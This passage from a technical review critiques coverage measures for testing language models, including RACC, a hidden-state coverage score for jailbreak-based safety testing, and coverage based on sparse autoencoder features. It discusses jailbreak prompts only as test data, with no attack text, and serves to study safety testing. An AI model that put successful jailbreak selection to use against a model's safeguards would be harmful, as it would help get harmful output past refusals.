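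| | Errors in 10,000 texts | Fall in BLEU | Reported time, classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | 1,589 | 7.11% | Not given |
| Guided by NC | 1,604 | 7.56% | 97 seconds |
| Guided by NBC | 1,815 | 7.94% | 115 seconds |
| Guided by SNAC | 1,801 | 7.61% | 157 seconds |
| Guided by all three | 2,045 | 10.65% | 265 seconds |

The headline gain of 4.56 per cent is actually 4.56 percentage points, the difference between 20.45 and 15.89 per cent, and it applies only to the three criteria together. In relative terms, the search found 29 per cent more errors, which is closer to LeCov's gain of a third on LLaMA2-7B. NC alone found only 15 more errors than random changes, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

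Ren's introduction gives the gain from guidance as 3.35 per cent instead, which matches none of the results. The closest is the extra fall in BLEU with all three criteria, 3.54 points, but nothing confirms that Ren meant this result.

The comparison may also favour coverage. The random baseline seems to change only the initial texts, whereas the guided search can keep changing texts it has already changed. Repeated changes make real errors more likely, but also false errors, where the original label no longer applies. Using three criteria together returns more texts to the queue, because a text only has to increase coverage on one of them. A fairer baseline would return the same number of texts to the queue at random, as Xie and colleagues' random acceptance was designed to do.

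At its rate of 15.89 per cent, random search would need about 2,870 more texts to find 2,045 errors. If the reported 265 seconds are the extra time coverage takes, random search would be faster at more than about 11 texts a second. A graphics card can easily process that many with BERT and short texts, though perhaps not with Llama-2. For generation tasks, the time for all three criteria rose to about 7,700 seconds, or just over two hours.

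## RACC: coverage of safety-related directions

Neuron criteria count every neuron, whatever it responds to, which helps explain why harmless noise can raise coverage about as much as errors do. RACC (representation-aware coverage criteria) instead measures coverage of 64 directions in a model's hidden states along which harmful prompts differ from one another. Wei, Zhang and colleagues (2026) released it in February under the title *RACA* and renamed it *RACC* in a later version. They wanted a safety-testing score that rises with jailbreak prompts and hardly changes with paraphrases or harmless prompts.

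### From harmful prompts to directions

A tester can treat a hidden state as a point in a space with one dimension for each of its numbers. Work on representation engineering has found directions in this space that go with particular concepts, such as truthfulness. RACC looks for directions related to harm in four steps:

1. The tester collects a calibration set, by default 100 harmful prompts that represent the harms of interest.
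2. The model reads each prompt, and the tester records the hidden states at layers 15 to 18 of 32. Earlier studies had found that middle layers hold the most information about meaning.
3. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds the direction along which the calibration prompts are most spread out, then the most spread-out direction at right angles to the first, and so on up to 64.
4. The tester projects the hidden state of each test prompt onto these directions, computes coverage from the results and averages it over the four layers.

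The projection gives one number for each direction, which Wei and colleagues call a concept activation. With $h(x)$ for the hidden state of prompt $x$, $\mu$ for the average hidden state of the calibration set and $v_j$ for direction $j$,

$$f_j(x)=v_j^{T}\,(h(x)-\mu)$$

Suppose each hidden state has only two numbers, the calibration average is (1, 1) and one direction is (0.8, 0.6). A prompt with the hidden state (7, 5) differs from the average by (6, 4), so its activation along this direction is 0.8 × 6 + 0.6 × 4 = 7.2.

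### The six criteria

Safety feature coverage (SFC) is NC with directions in place of neurons and a default threshold $\epsilon$ of 5.0. With $F$ for the set of directions,

$$\mathrm{SFC}(T)=\frac{|\{j\in F:\ f_j(x)>\epsilon\ \text{for at least one } x\in T\}|}{|F|}$$

Pairwise concept coverage (PCC) counts pairs of directions that pass a lower threshold, 2.5, on the same prompt:

$$\mathrm{PCC}(T)=\frac{|\{(i,j):\ i<j,\ f_i(x)>\epsilon \text{ and } f_j(x)>\epsilon\ \text{for at least one } x\in T\}|}{|F|\,(|F|-1)/2}$$

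Sixty-four directions form 2,016 pairs. Because PCC requires both directions in a pair to be active in one input, it could in principle register a combination like DeepXplore's red-nosed clown, something NC cannot do.

The other four criteria are:

- Top-k feature coverage (TKFC) is the share of directions that rank among the k strongest on at least one test, with k set to 2.
- Feature intensity coverage (FIC) applies KMNC to directions, with ten bins for each.
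- Semantic cluster coverage (SCC) sorts the calibration prompts into 32 clusters and reports the share of clusters that are nearest to at least one test.
- Cluster boundary coverage (CBC) looks for tests that lie more than a set distance, 8.0, from even the nearest cluster centre.

The printed formula for CBC divides by the number of tests, so adding an ordinary test could lower the score. The published scores for Vicuna don't fit that formula. They are multiples of 1/128, as expected from a share of 32 clusters averaged over four layers.

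Take a toy case with four directions and three prompts:

| | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction A | 7.2 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
| Direction B | −0.4 | 6.1 | 2.0 |
| Direction C | 2.6 | 3.0 | −8.0 |
| Direction D | 1.1 | 0.5 | 2.0 |

Only A and B ever pass 5.0, so SFC is 2/4, or 50 per cent. At the lower threshold of 2.5, prompt 1 covers the pair A and C, and prompt 2 covers B and C. Prompt 3 covers no pair because it has only one direction above 2.5. PCC is therefore 2/6, or 33 per cent.

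### The sign of a direction

The strongest response in the table, −8.0 for prompt 3 on direction C, is not counted because it is negative. But PCA does not determine which end of a direction is positive. C and its opposite account for the same spread among the calibration prompts, and the software picks one by a convention unrelated to meaning. If it had picked the other, the values for C would be −2.6, −3.0 and 8.0. SFC would rise to 75 per cent and PCC would fall to 1/6, or 17 per cent, with the same model and prompts. SCC and CBC would not change because they depend only on distances.

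Wei and colleagues print the signed formula but call the activation a "magnitude", and the later version uses absolute values when it sets thresholds automatically. Absolute values also better fit one of their examples, in which a prompt fell in the lowest of the ten FIC bins on all 64 directions. This is hardly possible with signed values, because the prompt would have to lie near the negative extreme of every direction at once. With absolute values, it would only have to be close to the calibration average.

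Absolute values make the score independent of the convention, but they also merge the two ends of a direction. If prompts about weapons lie at one end and prompts about harassment at the other, a suite with only one of the two would cover the direction. Counting the ends as separate items, as neuron boundary coverage does with high and low outputs, would distinguish them and keep the score independent of the convention.

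### Adding benign prompts

The main experiment used three chat models, Vicuna-7B, Llama-2-7B and Qwen-2.5-7B, and harmful prompts from two benchmarks. One was *SORRY-Bench*, which Tinghao Xie and colleagues (2025), a different team from LeCov's, used to evaluate how more than 50 models refuse harmful requests. It has over 400 prompts in 44 categories. The other was the toxic part of ORBench, which has thousands of prompts in 10 categories.

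Wei and colleagues started with a base suite of harmful prompts and added one of four things: more harmful prompts from the same benchmark, paraphrases written by Vicuna, benign prompts from Alpaca, or jailbreaks. They counted a benchmark prompt as a jailbreak if the model answered it without refusing. They also made suites by substitution, as Zhou and colleagues did.

The extra harmful prompts are a control that Zhou and colleagues' study lacked. They show how much coverage rises just because the suite has grown. Under a good criterion, coverage should rise more than that with jailbreaks and less with paraphrases or benign prompts. The next table gives the average change over the three models, first for the six RACC criteria together and then for five neuron criteria with settings based on Zhou and colleagues' study.

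| | RACC, SorryBench | Neurons, SorryBench | RACC, ORBench | Neurons, ORBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts added | +5.82% | +8.75% | +11.02% | +7.90% |
| Paraphrases added | +1.74% | +7.77% | +6.74% | +21.65% |
| Benign prompts added | +0.76% | +21.56% | +2.68% | +43.26% |
| Jailbreaks added | +7.67% | +9.60% | +17.89% | +12.89% |
| Paraphrases substituted | −7.00% | −0.60% | −8.34% | +6.73% |
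| Benign prompts substituted | −4.90% | +16.76% | −9.57% | +30.35% |
| Jailbreaks substituted | +3.32% | +1.58% | +11.28% | +0.70% |

RACC's averages follow the intended order on both benchmarks. The neuron average rises most with benign prompts, a result Wei and colleagues call "catastrophically misleading". But that average is a plain mean of the percentage changes in five very different scores. On SorryBench, the changes were 0.56 per cent for NC, 8.45 for NLC, 27.97 for TKNC, 29.94 for TFC and 40.88 for TKNP, so TKNC, TFC and TKNP account for 92 per cent of the total.

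NC started at 0.99, so it had almost no room to rise. TKNC started at about 0.01, so its 28 per cent rise added only about 0.3 percentage points. TFC rose only on Qwen and did not change on the other two models. TKNP again seems to have counted prompts. On Qwen it was 200 for the base suite and rose by exactly 25 per cent with every kind of addition, as it would if 200 prompts, and then 50 more, each had their own pattern.

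The 21.56 per cent figure therefore doesn't measure how much more of the network the benign prompts exercised. It is still believable that they exercised more than extra harmful prompts did, since they also raised TKNC and NLC much more. That isn't a defect in a general measure of coverage, because requests for recipes and summaries probably use parts of a model that harmful requests don't. Such requests are wasted only on a tester who wants to know whether the model refuses harmful requests, and even that tester may want some of them to check that the model doesn't refuse everything.

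RACC's small response has two possible explanations. Its directions describe how harmful prompts differ from one another, so the differences between a recipe and a poem may largely lie along other directions. The response could also reflect the source of the prompts, because the calibration prompts came from the same benchmark as the base suite, while the benign prompts came from a different dataset with its own style. Testing harmless prompts written in the style of SorryBench would help separate the effect of harm from that of the source.

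### Jailbreaks against ordinary harmful prompts

On average, coverage rises more with jailbreaks than with ordinary harmful prompts, but individual criteria sometimes don't respond as intended. On SorryBench, SFC rose by 5.01 per cent with jailbreaks and 5.18 per cent with ordinary harmful prompts. CBC fell by 0.39 per cent when jailbreaks replaced ordinary prompts. On ORBench, TKFC rose slightly more with paraphrases (15.36 per cent) than with new harmful prompts (15.19 per cent), although paraphrases should add very little.

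In the first version, jailbreaks raised coverage more than ordinary harmful prompts did in 30 of the 36 combinations of criterion, model and benchmark. They raised it less in four combinations, all on Vicuna with SorryBench. There was no difference in the other two, both on Qwen with ORBench, where SFC and PCC were already at their maximum. Qwen's base suites had SFC scores of 0.99 and 1.00 and PCC scores of 1.00, so a threshold that works for Vicuna or Llama is too low for Qwen. NC likewise needs a different threshold for each model.

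To deal with this, the later version adds AdaRACC, which derives the settings from the calibration set. For SFC and PCC, it sets the threshold at the 90th percentile of the absolute activations in that set. It then limits the threshold to the range the researchers had already tried (3 to 8 for SFC), which may still be too low for a model with much larger activations.

The later version also contains the strongest evidence against the claim about jailbreaks, an experiment that varies each criterion's settings on Vicuna and reports results for both benchmarks. Wei and colleagues write that the gain from jailbreaks "consistently and substantially exceeds" the gains from the other additions. But in the published scores, ordinary harmful prompts raised coverage more than jailbreaks in 29 of the 36 fixed settings, jailbreaks raised it more in four, and three were ties. The results with AdaRACC's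 thresholds don't support the claim either. On SorryBench, SFC rose by 29.24 per cent with ordinary prompts and 3.57 per cent with jailbreaks. The quoted claim may be left over from the first version, which averaged the same kind of experiment over three models and found jailbreaks ahead in 17 of 18 settings.

Chance may explain much of the disagreement. Across the two versions, four experiments include the same default configuration: Vicuna-7B, SorryBench, 100 calibration prompts and 64 directions. These are the changes in the six-criterion average, with the last row calculated from the separate criteria:

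| Experiment | Harmful prompts added | Jailbreaks added | Benign prompts added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main comparison | +7.62% | +7.63% | +1.00% |
| Size of the calibration set | +5.76% | +10.20% | +0.22% |
| Number of directions | +7.65% | +7.94% | +5.01% |
| Settings of the criteria | +7.51% | +4.53% | +1.32% |

Jailbreaks added anywhere from 4.4 points more coverage than ordinary harmful prompts to 3.0 points less. Random sampling of prompts could produce this spread, especially if each suite gained only about 50 prompts. The finding that benign prompts add less coverage than harmful ones is much better supported, because it held in all four experiments.

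Even where jailbreaks do score higher, the experiment's design favours them. Wei and colleagues prioritised successful jailbreaks when choosing the calibration prompts, then tested whether other successful jailbreaks from the same benchmark scored well. A model tends to comply with some categories of request more than others, so the two sets of jailbreaks probably share topics. The directions could therefore reflect those topics rather than what makes a jailbreak work.

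### Choosing which prompts to run

The researchers next used RACC to select prompts from a pool of 50 per cent new harmful prompts, 40 per cent paraphrases and 10 per cent benign prompts. Starting from 200 harmful prompts, they kept each candidate that raised coverage by more than a threshold. New harmful prompts made up 70 per cent of the selection on SorryBench and 67 per cent on ORBench. With the neuron average, they made up 39 per cent on SorryBench and 50 per cent on ORBench.

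Choosing at random would give 50 per cent, so RACC did better than chance and the neuron average did no better or worse. But the share doesn't show how many useful prompts a method discards, and a strict threshold could produce a high share by keeping only a handful. The researchers set different thresholds for the two methods, 0.01 for RACC and 0.0005 for neurons, after what they call simple calibration.

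A second task used a pool of successful and failed jailbreaks. Successful ones made up 83 per cent of RACC's selection on SorryBench and 71 per cent on ORBench, compared with 53 and 47 per cent for the neuron average. On Qwen with SorryBench, every prompt RACC selected was a successful jailbreak. These figures are impressive, but the calibration set's priority for successful jailbreaks affects them too. A useful baseline would ignore the model's internals and select the prompts closest to the calibration set in wording or category. If that baseline also reached 83 per cent, testers would not need hidden states.

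RACC also ran on a larger model, Vicuna-13B. On SorryBench its average rose by 7.88 per cent with jailbreaks, 1.40 per cent with ordinary harmful prompts and 0.38 per cent with benign ones. Paraphrases raised it by 2.61 per cent, more than new prompts did, although paraphrases should add less coverage. Thirteen billion parameters is still small for a chatbot, and Wei and colleagues leave larger models as an open question. Testers who can reach a model only through a company's interface cannot use RACC, because they cannot see the model's hidden states.

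### The calibration set decides what can count

RACC takes its list of items to cover from the calibration set, whereas in ordinary software the list comes from the code. RACC's list can be incomplete, and the score would not show it. Suppose the tester of the parcel function had counted only the lines that earlier parcels had run, and none of those parcels came from a member. The faulty discount on line 9 would not be on the list, and a suite could reach 100 per cent without running it.

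If no calibration prompt concerns a certain harm, nothing in the data would lead PCA to include a direction for it. A hidden state in Llama-2-7B has 4,096 dimensions, so the 64 directions that RACC counts leave 4,032 orthogonal to them. A prompt could differ greatly from the calibration set along those 4,032 and still have zero activation on all 64. SCC would assign the prompt to the nearest existing cluster, as if it were a familiar harm. CBC is meant to detect unusual prompts, but it measures distance within the same 64 directions, so it would also miss this one.

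The later version's results on the diversity of risks support the same conclusion, because harms outside the calibration set scored lower. To judge adequacy, a tester needs the opposite, since a prompt about an untested harm should raise coverage more than another prompt about a familiar one.

Calibrating on successful jailbreaks could make the gap worse. If a model refuses every request in some category, that category may be missing from the calibration set, and RACC would then have no items to reward a search for the first prompt that gets through. A hundred prompts also average little more than two for each of SorryBench's 44 categories.

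Wei and colleagues tested smaller calibration sets on Vicuna with SorryBench. With 10 calibration prompts, average coverage rose more for ordinary harmful prompts (1.71 per cent) than for jailbreaks (0.73 per cent). With 20, it rose more for jailbreaks, as intended (4.56 per cent against 3.70), and the gap was larger with 50 and with 100. They conclude that the calibration set does not need to be large or carefully chosen.

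That conclusion is too generous for two reasons. The small sets still came from the same benchmark as the tests, so the experiment varied the number of prompts without removing whole kinds of harm. The number of items also depends on the number of prompts, because $m$ points can define at most $m-1$ directions around their average. Ten prompts allow nine directions and 20 allow 19, so the scores for different sizes are shares of different lists. (The later version even reports a result for 128 directions, although 100 prompts allow only 99 unless each contributes more than one hidden state per layer.)

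Wei and colleagues suggest that human experts choose prompts to match the model's safety rules. That is sensible, but someone must then list the harms before measuring internal coverage. A tester with such a list could also directly count how many of its categories the test suite includes. RACC could still be useful within a category, for example by showing that the model represents 30 prompts about fraud in nearly the same way.

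### Principal components and concepts

The criteria are named as if each direction were a concept. To support this, Wei and colleagues examined the prompts with the highest activations for five of the first ten directions on Vicuna with ORBench. They labelled the directions deception, workplace harassment, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and described each as an "orthogonal, semantically coherent safety concept". The top prompts for the deception direction, about fake news and manipulated reviews, came from two of the benchmark's categories, so the direction may reflect a similarity that those categories don't capture.

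Each direction could reflect the form of the request as much as the harm, because the example prompts in each category have similar forms. Both prompts for deception ask the model to write a guide or tutorial. Both prompts for violence ask how to make a weapon at home, in the same words except for the weapon. Both prompts for sexual content ask the model to explain a concept and its implications. Researchers could test this by varying the form while keeping the harm fixed, then varying the harm while keeping the form fixed, and comparing how the activation changes.

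Other examples cast further doubt on the idea of 64 safety concepts. The prompt that added most to PCC asks how the model protects user data from hackers, which seems harmless. It passed the threshold on 24 directions and so covered 276 pairs of directions, almost 14 per cent of the total. For TKFC, the researchers highlight a prompt because its two strongest directions are both safety features. But this is true of every prompt, because RACC counts all 64 directions as safety features.

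TKFC also gave an odd result on Vicuna. With k set to 1, every suite scored 1/64, which means that a single direction was the strongest for every prompt. Activations are supposed to be measured from the calibration average, so the calibration prompts can't all be high on one direction. Either the test prompts differ consistently from the calibration prompts, or the code does not centre the values as described. With the default k of 2, that direction is presumably in the top two for every prompt, so TKFC mostly records which direction comes second.

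PCA ranks directions by how much the calibration prompts vary along them, regardless of whether that variation matters for safety. The prompts may vary in length, grammar or topic as well as in harm. PCA also requires all the directions to be at right angles to each other, although harms such as harassment and threats are related. If two directions account for similar amounts of variation, replacing a few calibration prompts can rotate both, so "direction 12" may then mean something different. A larger dictionary of features learned from ordinary text would not need its features to be at right angles, and it would not depend on a hundred chosen prompts.

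## Sparse autoencoder features as the items to be covered

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small network that learns a dictionary of directions, called features, from a language model's activations on large amounts of text. Dictionaries often have tens of thousands of features, and each can have a written label, such as "Cooking time durations in recipe instructions". If the coverage items are features, a tester can read a list of what the suite has missed, which isn't possible with neurons or with RACC's directions from a calibration set.

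### From activations to labelled features

Single neurons make awkward coverage items because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. A common explanation is the superposition hypothesis, which holds that a model represents more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and using only a few at a time. An SAE tries to recover those directions. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, describe its two steps, for an activation vector $x$, as

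$$z=f(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \hat x=W_{\text{dec}}z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

The encoder turns $x$ into a much longer list $z$, which has one number per feature and is mostly zeros. The decoder multiplies each active feature's direction by its number and adds up the results to rebuild $x$. Standard training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert x-\hat x\rVert_2^2+\lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\right]$$

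The first term penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises total activation, which favours using few features. Some newer SAEs enforce sparsity directly. A TopK SAE, for example, keeps only the $k$ largest activations for each token.

Suppose an activation vector is (3, 4) and the dictionary contains the directions A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (0.6, 0.8). Both 3A + 4B and 5C rebuild the vector exactly, but the total activation is 7 for the first and 5 for the second, so the penalty favours C alone. Neuron coverage with a threshold of 1 would count both numbers in the vector as covered, whereas feature coverage would count only C.

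The labels usually come from another language model, which reads the passages that activate a feature most strongly and describes what they have in common. *Less is Enough* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) gives examples from a dictionary used to detect toxic requests. The top passages for one feature were about robbing banks and houses, those for another were about cheating in exams, and those for a third each consisted of the word "According".

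Feature coverage is then NC with features in place of neurons. With $F$ for the set of features, $g_i(x)$ for the highest activation of feature $i$ at any token of input $x$, and $\delta$ for a threshold,

$$\mathrm{FC}(T)=\frac{|\{i\in F:\ g_i(x)>\delta\ \text{for at least one } x\in T\}|}{|F|}$$

### Concepts that benchmarks miss

In *Uncovering Competency Gaps in Large Language Models and Their Benchmarks*, Bohacek, Scherrer and colleagues (2026) use SAE features, which they call concepts, to look for subjects that benchmarks rarely test and subjects on which models do badly.

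Their coverage score takes account of how strongly each concept is active. For each benchmark question $i$, they average the activation of concept $c$ over the tokens to get $s_{c,i}$, so long questions don't count for more than short ones. For a benchmark $b$ with questions $D_b$ and a dictionary of $K$ concepts, the score is

$$\chi_{\text{bench}}(b,c)=\frac{\sum_{i\in D_b}s_{c,i}}{\frac1K\sum_{c'}\sum_{i\in D_b}s_{c',i}}$$

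A score of 1 means the concept is as active as the average concept in that benchmark. Bohacek and colleagues average this score over all benchmarks and call a concept missing if the result is close to zero.

A second score measures how well the model does on each concept. If $m(i)$ is the model's mark on question $i$, from 0 to 1, then

$$\chi_{\text{model}}(b,c)=\frac{\sum_{i\in D_b}m(i)\,s_{c,i}}{\sum_{i\in D_b}s_{c,i}}$$

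Suppose three questions activate a concept at strengths of 4, 1 and 0, and the model gets only the second wrong. The score is 4/5, or 0.8, and the third question does not affect it.

A concept's coverage score can fall when someone adds tests, which Kim and colleagues say should never happen to a coverage measure. If a concept has a total activation of 2 and the average is 1, its score is 2. Adding questions on other subjects could raise the average to 2, which would lower the score to 1 even though no question about the concept was removed. The score therefore measures how balanced a benchmark is. The share of concepts that are not missing is closer to coverage in the usual sense.

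The main results are for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ten benchmarks of factual knowledge, mathematics, reasoning and social bias. Together, the ten benchmarks missed 314 concepts, or about 1 per cent. Individually, all but one missed at least 30 per cent. Bohacek and colleagues also tested four other open models, from the Gemma, Mistral, Qwen and DeepSeek families, none with more than 8 billion parameters.

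Missing concepts are not necessarily a fault, since a mathematics benchmark doesn't need questions about football. A language model judged between 4.9 and 34.5 per cent of Llama's concepts relevant, depending on the benchmark. But some missing concepts did seem within a benchmark's scope. For example, AGI Eval, which uses questions from human exams, lacked "The need for thorough and objective assessment of evidence". Across the whole suite, English football was among the best-covered concepts, while many of the least-covered concerned the assistant's conduct, such as keeping professional boundaries in role play or explaining its limitations.

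The most convincing gap is in SWE-Bench, a benchmark of software repairs. Compilation and computer security were among its most underrepresented concepts, and none of the twelve software projects it draws on is a compiler or a security tool. This confirms that the method can find a real gap, although this one could also be found by reading the list of projects.

The results about the model's weaknesses are harder to interpret. Llama did best on concepts related to coding and offers of help, and worst on concepts including polite refusal, historical dates, palindromes and addition. The activations come from the text of the question and the scores come from the benchmark, so a low score for polite refusal means that the model did badly on questions that activated that feature. Those questions may not have called for a refusal. Another weak concept was adjusting the contrast of images, which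 a text-only model cannot do. Bohacek and colleagues traced this concept to image metadata, scripts and tutorials. They also warn that a concept may score badly just because it appears in hard questions.

The scores were fairly stable in validation. In 100 repetitions that each dropped a random 20 per cent of the questions, the standard deviation was 0.014 for the model scores and 0.025 for coverage. Using Gemma's dictionary to analyse Llama gave similar themes, though not the same individual concepts. Removing the 100 questions most closely tied to the best-scoring concepts lowered the median model score by 0.6 per cent, and removing the 100 most closely tied to the worst-scoring concepts raised it by 1.3 per cent. Changes in these directions are almost guaranteed, because a concept scores well when the model correctly answers the questions that activate it. None of these checks involved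 writing questions about a missing concept to see whether the model would fail them.

### Features missing from training data

Li and colleagues measure the feature coverage of training data, so they do not assess whether a test suite is adequate. Their study is still useful here because they filled the gaps they found and measured what changed.

They start with an anchor set, a large collection of texts related to the task. A language model decides which features are relevant, for example those about crime when the task is to detect toxic requests. Feature activation coverage (FAC) is

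$$\mathrm{FAC}=\frac{|F_{\text{data}}|}{|F_{\text{anchor}}|}$$

where $F_{\text{anchor}}$ is the set of relevant features that fire on the anchor set and $F_{\text{data}}$ is the set that fire on the training data. If 50 relevant features fire on the anchor set and the training data activates 30 of them and no others, FAC is 60 per cent and 20 features are missing. For each missing feature, the researchers then generate new examples:

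1. A language model writes a few candidate texts from the feature's label.
2. The SAE measures how strongly each candidate activates the feature, and the researchers pick one strong and one weak example.
3. The language model sees this pair and writes more texts.
4. The researchers keep the texts that activate the feature most strongly, provided they pass a threshold.

Training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on the new examples gave better results than seven other ways of generating data:

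| Task and measure | Baseline | Best of the seven other methods | Li and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detecting toxic requests, area under the precision-recall curve | 38.97% | 58.83% | 62.60% |
| Judging which answer people prefer, accuracy | 62.90% | 72.75% | 76.22% |
| Following instructions, length-adjusted win rate | 1.80% | 11.26% | 20.27% |

On a fourth task, steering the model's behaviour, the two measures rose by 24 and 42 points. In the toxicity task, FAC had a correlation of 0.95 with performance. Other advantages of the better training sets might explain this correlation, but a further experiment makes that less likely. The researchers generated sets of 200 examples that covered 30, 60, 90 or 100 per cent of the missing features, and performance rose with coverage.

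The size of the gain is less certain. Llama's toxicity score after training is 62.60 per cent in the main comparison but 49.12 per cent in a comparison of model families, possibly because the experimental settings differed. With the lower score, the gain would be 10 points instead of 24, and the method would rank below six of the seven others.

The features may not need to come from the model itself. Qwen2-7B-Instruct improved more when the missing features came from Llama's dictionary than when they came from its own, by 1.60 to 5.13 per cent. Li and colleagues take this as evidence that different models share a feature space. One would also expect this result if the dictionary worked mainly as a very detailed list of topics. In that case, feature coverage would be closer to external coverage than its definition suggests.

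### What to divide by

A dictionary has a fixed number of features, but some never fire and many are irrelevant to any given task, so feature coverage depends on which features are counted. Suppose a test suite activates 36 of a dictionary's 100 features. Coverage of the whole dictionary is 36 per cent. If 10 features never fire on any text, coverage of the remaining 90 is 40 per cent. If only 30 features are relevant to the task and the suite activates 24 of them, coverage of the relevant features is 80 per cent.

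Bohacek and colleagues' finding that 1 per cent of concepts are missing depends on which features they count. They count about 45,000 concepts for Llama, but their concept ID numbers go up to 64,540. Nearly 20,000 features therefore seem to be left out of the total, perhaps because they have no usable label. Counting them as uncovered would lower coverage from 99 to about 70 per cent.

Figures for several dictionaries come from Joshi, Cintas and Speakman (2025), in *Enabling Precise Topic Alignment in Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders*, a study of steering a model's output towards chosen topics. They ran a varied set of reference prompts through each model and recorded which features fired. The next table gives coverage from a later version of the study, with the approximate number of features this represents:

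| Model | Features in the dictionary | Coverage | Features covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 32,000 | 71.9% | 23,000 |
| GPT-2 | 128,000 | 39.1% | 50,000 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 65,000 | 34.8% | 23,000 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 16,000 | 96.8% | 15,500 |

GPT-2's larger dictionary had about twice as many covered features as the smaller one, but they made up a much smaller share of the dictionary. A tester could therefore raise the coverage score by choosing a smaller dictionary. Coverage also depends on the layer. With about 16,000 prompts, several dictionaries for the first layer passed 99 per cent coverage, while those for deeper layers had lower coverage.

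Joshi and colleagues suggest that the uncovered features are either rare or dead (never firing). As with the empty sections in LeCov's KMAC, a tester can't easily tell which ones a new test could reach. Excluding every feature that stays inactive on a large body of text would remove the dead features but also some of the rare ones.

A feature can also stay inactive when the suite does include its concept. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (2026) found that features in TopK SAEs, especially rare ones, may stop firing when a text is reworded without changing its meaning. This tends to happen when the feature was only just among the $k$ strongest. In another failure, called absorption, a specialised feature fires in place of a broader one on some inputs. A feature for London might fire instead of one for cities, which would then appear uncovered.

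### Concepts missing from the dictionary

Like RACC's calibration set, an SAE's dictionary can leave out important concepts, and the coverage score won't show that they are missing. An SAE is trained on a sample of text and is unlikely to learn a feature for a subject that is rare or absent in that sample. Bohacek and colleagues acknowledge that their method can find gaps only among concepts that the SAE represents.

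Korznikov and colleagues tested how many features SAEs recover when the true features are known. They created 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space and made artificial activations by summing about 20 at a time. Some directions appeared far more often than others, as features do in real models. All four types of SAE explained about 71 per cent of the variance in the activations, but three recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the true directions, and the best, TopK, recovered 43 per cent. Nearly all the recovered directions were among the most frequent.

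Real activations may have more structure than random directions, so the percentages may not carry over to language models. But the bias towards frequent features is a serious concern for testing, because ordinary test suites probably already include common concepts. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, reports that specialised training samples can improve access to rare concepts. To use this remedy, a tester must already know which subjects to add.

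### Different dictionaries for one model

Two SAEs trained on the same model can also produce different lists of features. In *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026) compared SAEs trained on different amounts of data. They paired each smaller run's features one to one with those of a reference run on 500 million tokens, making the pairs as similar as possible overall. For one type of SAE on Gemma-2-2B, only 2 per cent of features matched closely after 5 million tokens, and 29 per cent after 50 million. Reconstruction was already close to that of the reference run at both points, so good reconstruction does not show that the list of features has stopped changing.

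More data may not remove the problem. Ghosh and colleagues report that Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data from different random starting points and got substantially different features. In reply, Gerasimov and colleagues found that the features that change between runs carry little information for reconstruction or prediction, and that groups of them span much the same space in each run. On this view, the SAEs capture the same information but divide it into features differently.

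The reply is more helpful for interpreting a model than for measuring coverage, because coverage counts individual features. If one dictionary has a single feature for dates and another has separate features for years, months and weekdays, a test suite that includes only years covers the only date feature in the first dictionary but one of three in the second. A tester could train several dictionaries and count only the features that recur, but this might exclude rare concepts. Comparing broad themes, as Bohacek and colleagues do, is more stable but loses some of the detail that makes features attractive.

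### SAEs against simpler methods

Researchers have also questioned whether SAEs offer much that simpler methods don't. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs with some parts fixed at, or held close to, their random starting values. These SAEs scored almost as well as fully trained ones on how interpretable their features were (0.87 against 0.90) and how well single features picked out known concepts (0.69 against 0.72), and slightly better on making targeted changes to the model (0.73 against 0.72). A readable label is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the feature.

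The mildest version of this baseline is less random than it sounds, because it lets a direction turn by up to 37 degrees. A direction that starts at right angles to a meaningful one can therefore reach a cosine similarity of 0.6 with it. But other versions keep the directions, or the encoder that determines when features fire, fixed.

SAE features have had mixed results against simpler methods on practical tasks. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Gallifant and colleagues in which classifiers built on SAE features outperformed those built on the last token's hidden state. Kantamneni and colleagues, also in 2025, found that the advantage shrank when the simpler classifier could use all the tokens. In a test of how well each method could make a model answer in a chosen language, a direction computed from average hidden states scored 84.5, and the SAE version of the same method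 scored 42.3. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not be the only reason for the gap.

Defenders reply that these tasks start from a known concept, whereas SAEs are most useful for discovering concepts that nobody has specified. Lamsiyah and colleagues broadly agree, recommending simpler methods for a known target and finding SAEs more compelling when researchers need a detailed vocabulary that they can reuse for many questions. Looking for gaps in a test suite fits that description well. Li and colleagues provide some evidence for features over simpler measures, since the variety of words, syntax and text embeddings in their training data was only weakly related to performance. For test suites, a fair comparison would be between SAE features and a language model that reads the prompts and lists the topics they leave out.

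### From uncovered features to undiscovered failures

Feature coverage would be evidence that a test suite is adequate if testing uncovered features tended to reveal failures the suite had missed. To check this, researchers could list the features an existing suite leaves uncovered and write new tests that activate them. They would also write two comparison groups of the same size and difficulty, one for features the suite already covers and one for topics a language model lists as missing. If the tests for uncovered features exposed more distinct failures than either comparison group, and did so again with a second dictionary, testers would have good reason to treat uncovered features as gaps.

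No one seems to have published such an experiment. A positive result is plausible, because Li and colleagues improved performance by adding training examples for missing features. But a model can do well on a concept missing from its test suite if it learned that concept during its original training, so gaps in a test suite need not correspond to failures.

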